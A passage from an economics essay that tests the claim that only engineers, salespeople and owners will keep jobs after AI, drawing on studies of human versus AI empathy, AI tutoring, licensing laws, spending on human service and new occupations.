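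Many people accept emotional support from AI, but they value it less than the same support from a person. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote replies to people who had described an emotional situation, and the researchers labelled each reply as coming from a person or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and people who wanted that kind of contact tended to choose a human.

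This is better evidence of a preference for people than most of the evidence about salespeople, because the replies were equally good under both labels. But people who prefer a human won't necessarily pay for one, and someone who is lonely at two in the morning usually has only AI to talk to.

People can also benefit from help that they know comes from a machine. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave adults with mental health problems access to a therapy chatbot called Therabot. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, and users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a therapist. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial shows that the chatbot was better than nothing, but not that it could replace a therapist.

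A home aide's work is more physical and includes washing people, dressing them and helping them use the toilet. Some people may come to prefer a machine for this because it is less embarrassing than help from a stranger. They may still want someone to talk to, but a visit for conversation can be shorter than one that includes a bath, and a relative might take it over. If robots could do the physical part safely, paid hours could fall a long way even if people still wanted human company.

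In teaching, AI is already good at explaining things to motivated students. In a Harvard physics course, students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from well-taught classes, and in less time (Kestin et al., 2025). But when students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, their practice scores rose by 48%, and on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it (Bastani et al., 2025). This was apparently because they had used it to get answers. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

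Schools also look after children while their parents work, and a chatbot can't stop a fight or notice that a child has come to school hungry. So a school that used AI for lessons would still need adults, but it might not need as many trained teachers. American teaching assistants earn an average of $38,290 a year, a little over half of what primary school teachers earn. Alpha School, a chain of private schools, already has its pupils learn academic subjects from software for about two hours a day, and it replaces teachers with adults it calls guides. It charges high fees and can afford to pay its guides well, but a school district that copied the model to save money probably wouldn't pay them well.

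### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Roughly a fifth of American workers hold a licence or certificate. In a licensed occupation, state law reserves certain tasks for licence holders. Since only a person can hold a licence, AI can do these tasks only under a licensed person's supervision or if the law changes. The number of jobs this protects depends on how much supervision the law requires, as it does for engineers who approve designs.

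Rules that set a minimum number of staff protect more jobs than licences alone do. California requires at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. Federal rules require two pilots on every airliner, although the autopilot flies most of the route. A hospital or airline that buys better AI can't reduce its staff below these minimums.

Some legislators have started to write rules specifically against AI. In 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, and allowed licensed therapists to use it mainly for administrative work. Since 2024 California has required the instructor of a community college course to be a person.

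Other governments are relaxing rules that require a human to do the work. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor. Driverless taxis operate because state governments changed or reinterpreted laws that assumed every car had a driver. Pressure for such changes will probably be strongest where there aren't enough doctors or nurses. But licensed workers are well organised and vote, so the rules may remain long after the technical reasons for them are gone.

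The law also can't make anyone use a licensed professional. Illinois law protects therapists from companies that sell AI therapy, but not from losing clients who talk to a general chatbot instead.

### How much would people pay for a human?

Some work could stay with people even if machines did it better, because customers or voters want a person to do it. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs discuss this possibility in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). Korinek calls these nostalgic jobs, and his examples include priests, judges and lawmakers. Athletes and live musicians are similar. People still watch humans play chess, even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

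Few people earn a living from chess, though, because millions of spectators can watch the same two players. Serving customers in person creates more jobs. The United States has about 2.3 million waiters and waitresses, although restaurants have known how to do without them for more than a century. In 1902 a company in Philadelphia opened an automat, where customers took their meals from coin-operated compartments. The chain's last American restaurant closed in 1991, and people still pay extra for table service. But the country also has 3.9 million fast food and counter workers, which suggests that many customers choose the cheaper option most of the time.

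Total demand for human service depends on the share of income people spend on it. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If people spent a tenth of that on work they wanted a human to do, the money could pay 50 million workers, nearly a third of today's workforce, $60,000 each. If AI then doubled the economy and people still spent a tenth, the money would cover twice as many jobs or twice the pay. Spending on that scale would be a large exception to the economic models in which labour's share of income falls towards zero.

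A tenth is only an assumption, and the true share could be much lower. People who say they prefer a human nurse or tutor might still choose a much cheaper machine, as the buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment wouldn't pay extra for human work. Children who grow up talking to AI may also have a weaker preference for humans. And if most income goes to a few owners of capital, demand for human workers would depend heavily on those owners' tastes, and such a small group wouldn't need many nurses.

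The three-role claim includes salespeople because customers prefer to deal with a human. That reason applies at least as well to nurses, nursery teachers, waiters and priests, because human contact is often part of the service they provide, whereas someone buying a blood analyser from a salesperson mainly wants the analyser.

### Occupations that don't exist yet

Any list of the jobs that will remain also leaves out the ones nobody has thought of yet. *New Frontiers*, by David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues (2024), measured how common such new jobs were in the past. The US Census Bureau classifies what people write on their census forms using an index that now has about 30,000 job titles. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions to find the titles added each decade, such as airplane designer in 1950, conference planner in 1990 and cybersecurity analyst in 2018. They estimated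 that about 60% of workers in 2018 had a job title that didn't exist in 1940.

The index records when officials added a title, which can be long after the work began. Officials added "sommelier" only in 2010, for example. A new title may also be a speciality within an old occupation, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that most people do work their grandparents wouldn't recognise.

Autor and colleagues also matched the titles and tasks to the text of patents. New titles appeared mostly in occupations where inventions augmented workers' labor, while automation reduced employment. The effect of automation has grown stronger since 1980, but the effect of augmentation hasn't. So new work doesn't automatically appear when machines take over old work.

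New job titles may also appear too slowly. If they reached 60% of employment over 78 years at a steady rate, they took over about 11% of employment per decade. AI might eliminate jobs much faster than that, and new titles would then have to appear several times faster than they did in the 20th century to keep everyone in work.

AI may also be able to do the new jobs, as Korinek and Suh argue. In earlier periods, a new kind of work was safe from automation until somebody designed a machine for it. A general-purpose AI system might be able to do some of it as soon as it appears. Prompt engineer, a person who writes instructions for AI, was a fashionable job title in 2023 but had largely faded by 2025, because models had become better at understanding ordinary requests and other employees had learned to write their own prompts.

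So far, AI has created few jobs compared with the size of the economy. LinkedIn estimated in January 2026 that AI had added 1.3 million jobs worldwide, including AI engineers and data annotators, who label examples for AI to learn from. That is less than one in 2,000 of the world's jobs. In the United States, there were about 262,000 data scientists and 37,000 computer research scientists in May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that these occupations will grow by 34.6% and 21.8% respectively by 2035, adding about 100,000 jobs in total. It expects firms that run data centres and similar infrastructure to add another 120,400 jobs, and office and administrative support to lose 752,100.

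Most of these new jobs are in engineering, broadly defined, as the three-role claim would predict. But official projections show more than eight times as many new jobs for care aides as for data scientists and computer research scientists. Forecasters also can't project an occupation that has no name yet, just as nobody in 1940 would have included cybersecurity analysts.

### What a defender of the claim could answer

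The claim may be only about office work, which is a fair reading because the executives who make such lists mostly run software companies. Without the 81 million hands-on and face-to-face workers, about 82 million American workers remain, and 56% of them are already in management, computing, engineering or sales. On this reading, the claim means that the other 36 million will lose their jobs. That is plausible for many clerks and bookkeepers, but much less so for judges, social workers and research scientists. This reading also leaves half the workforce in jobs that aren't on the list, so the claim would no longer describe what remains after widespread automation of the whole economy.

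The claim could be defended as describing a later stage, when robots can do physical work too, but by then AI could probably do most engineering as well. Today's robot statistics don't rule out such a stage. A robot that could replace a plumber would have to find out what the customer needs, work out what is wrong, plan a repair in an unfamiliar building, and check that it worked. These are also the parts of engineering that engineers say AI can't do. Software engineering might well be automated before the trades because it needs no robot.

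The reasons for keeping salespeople and owners might still hold at that stage, but they would protect human nurses and judges just as well.
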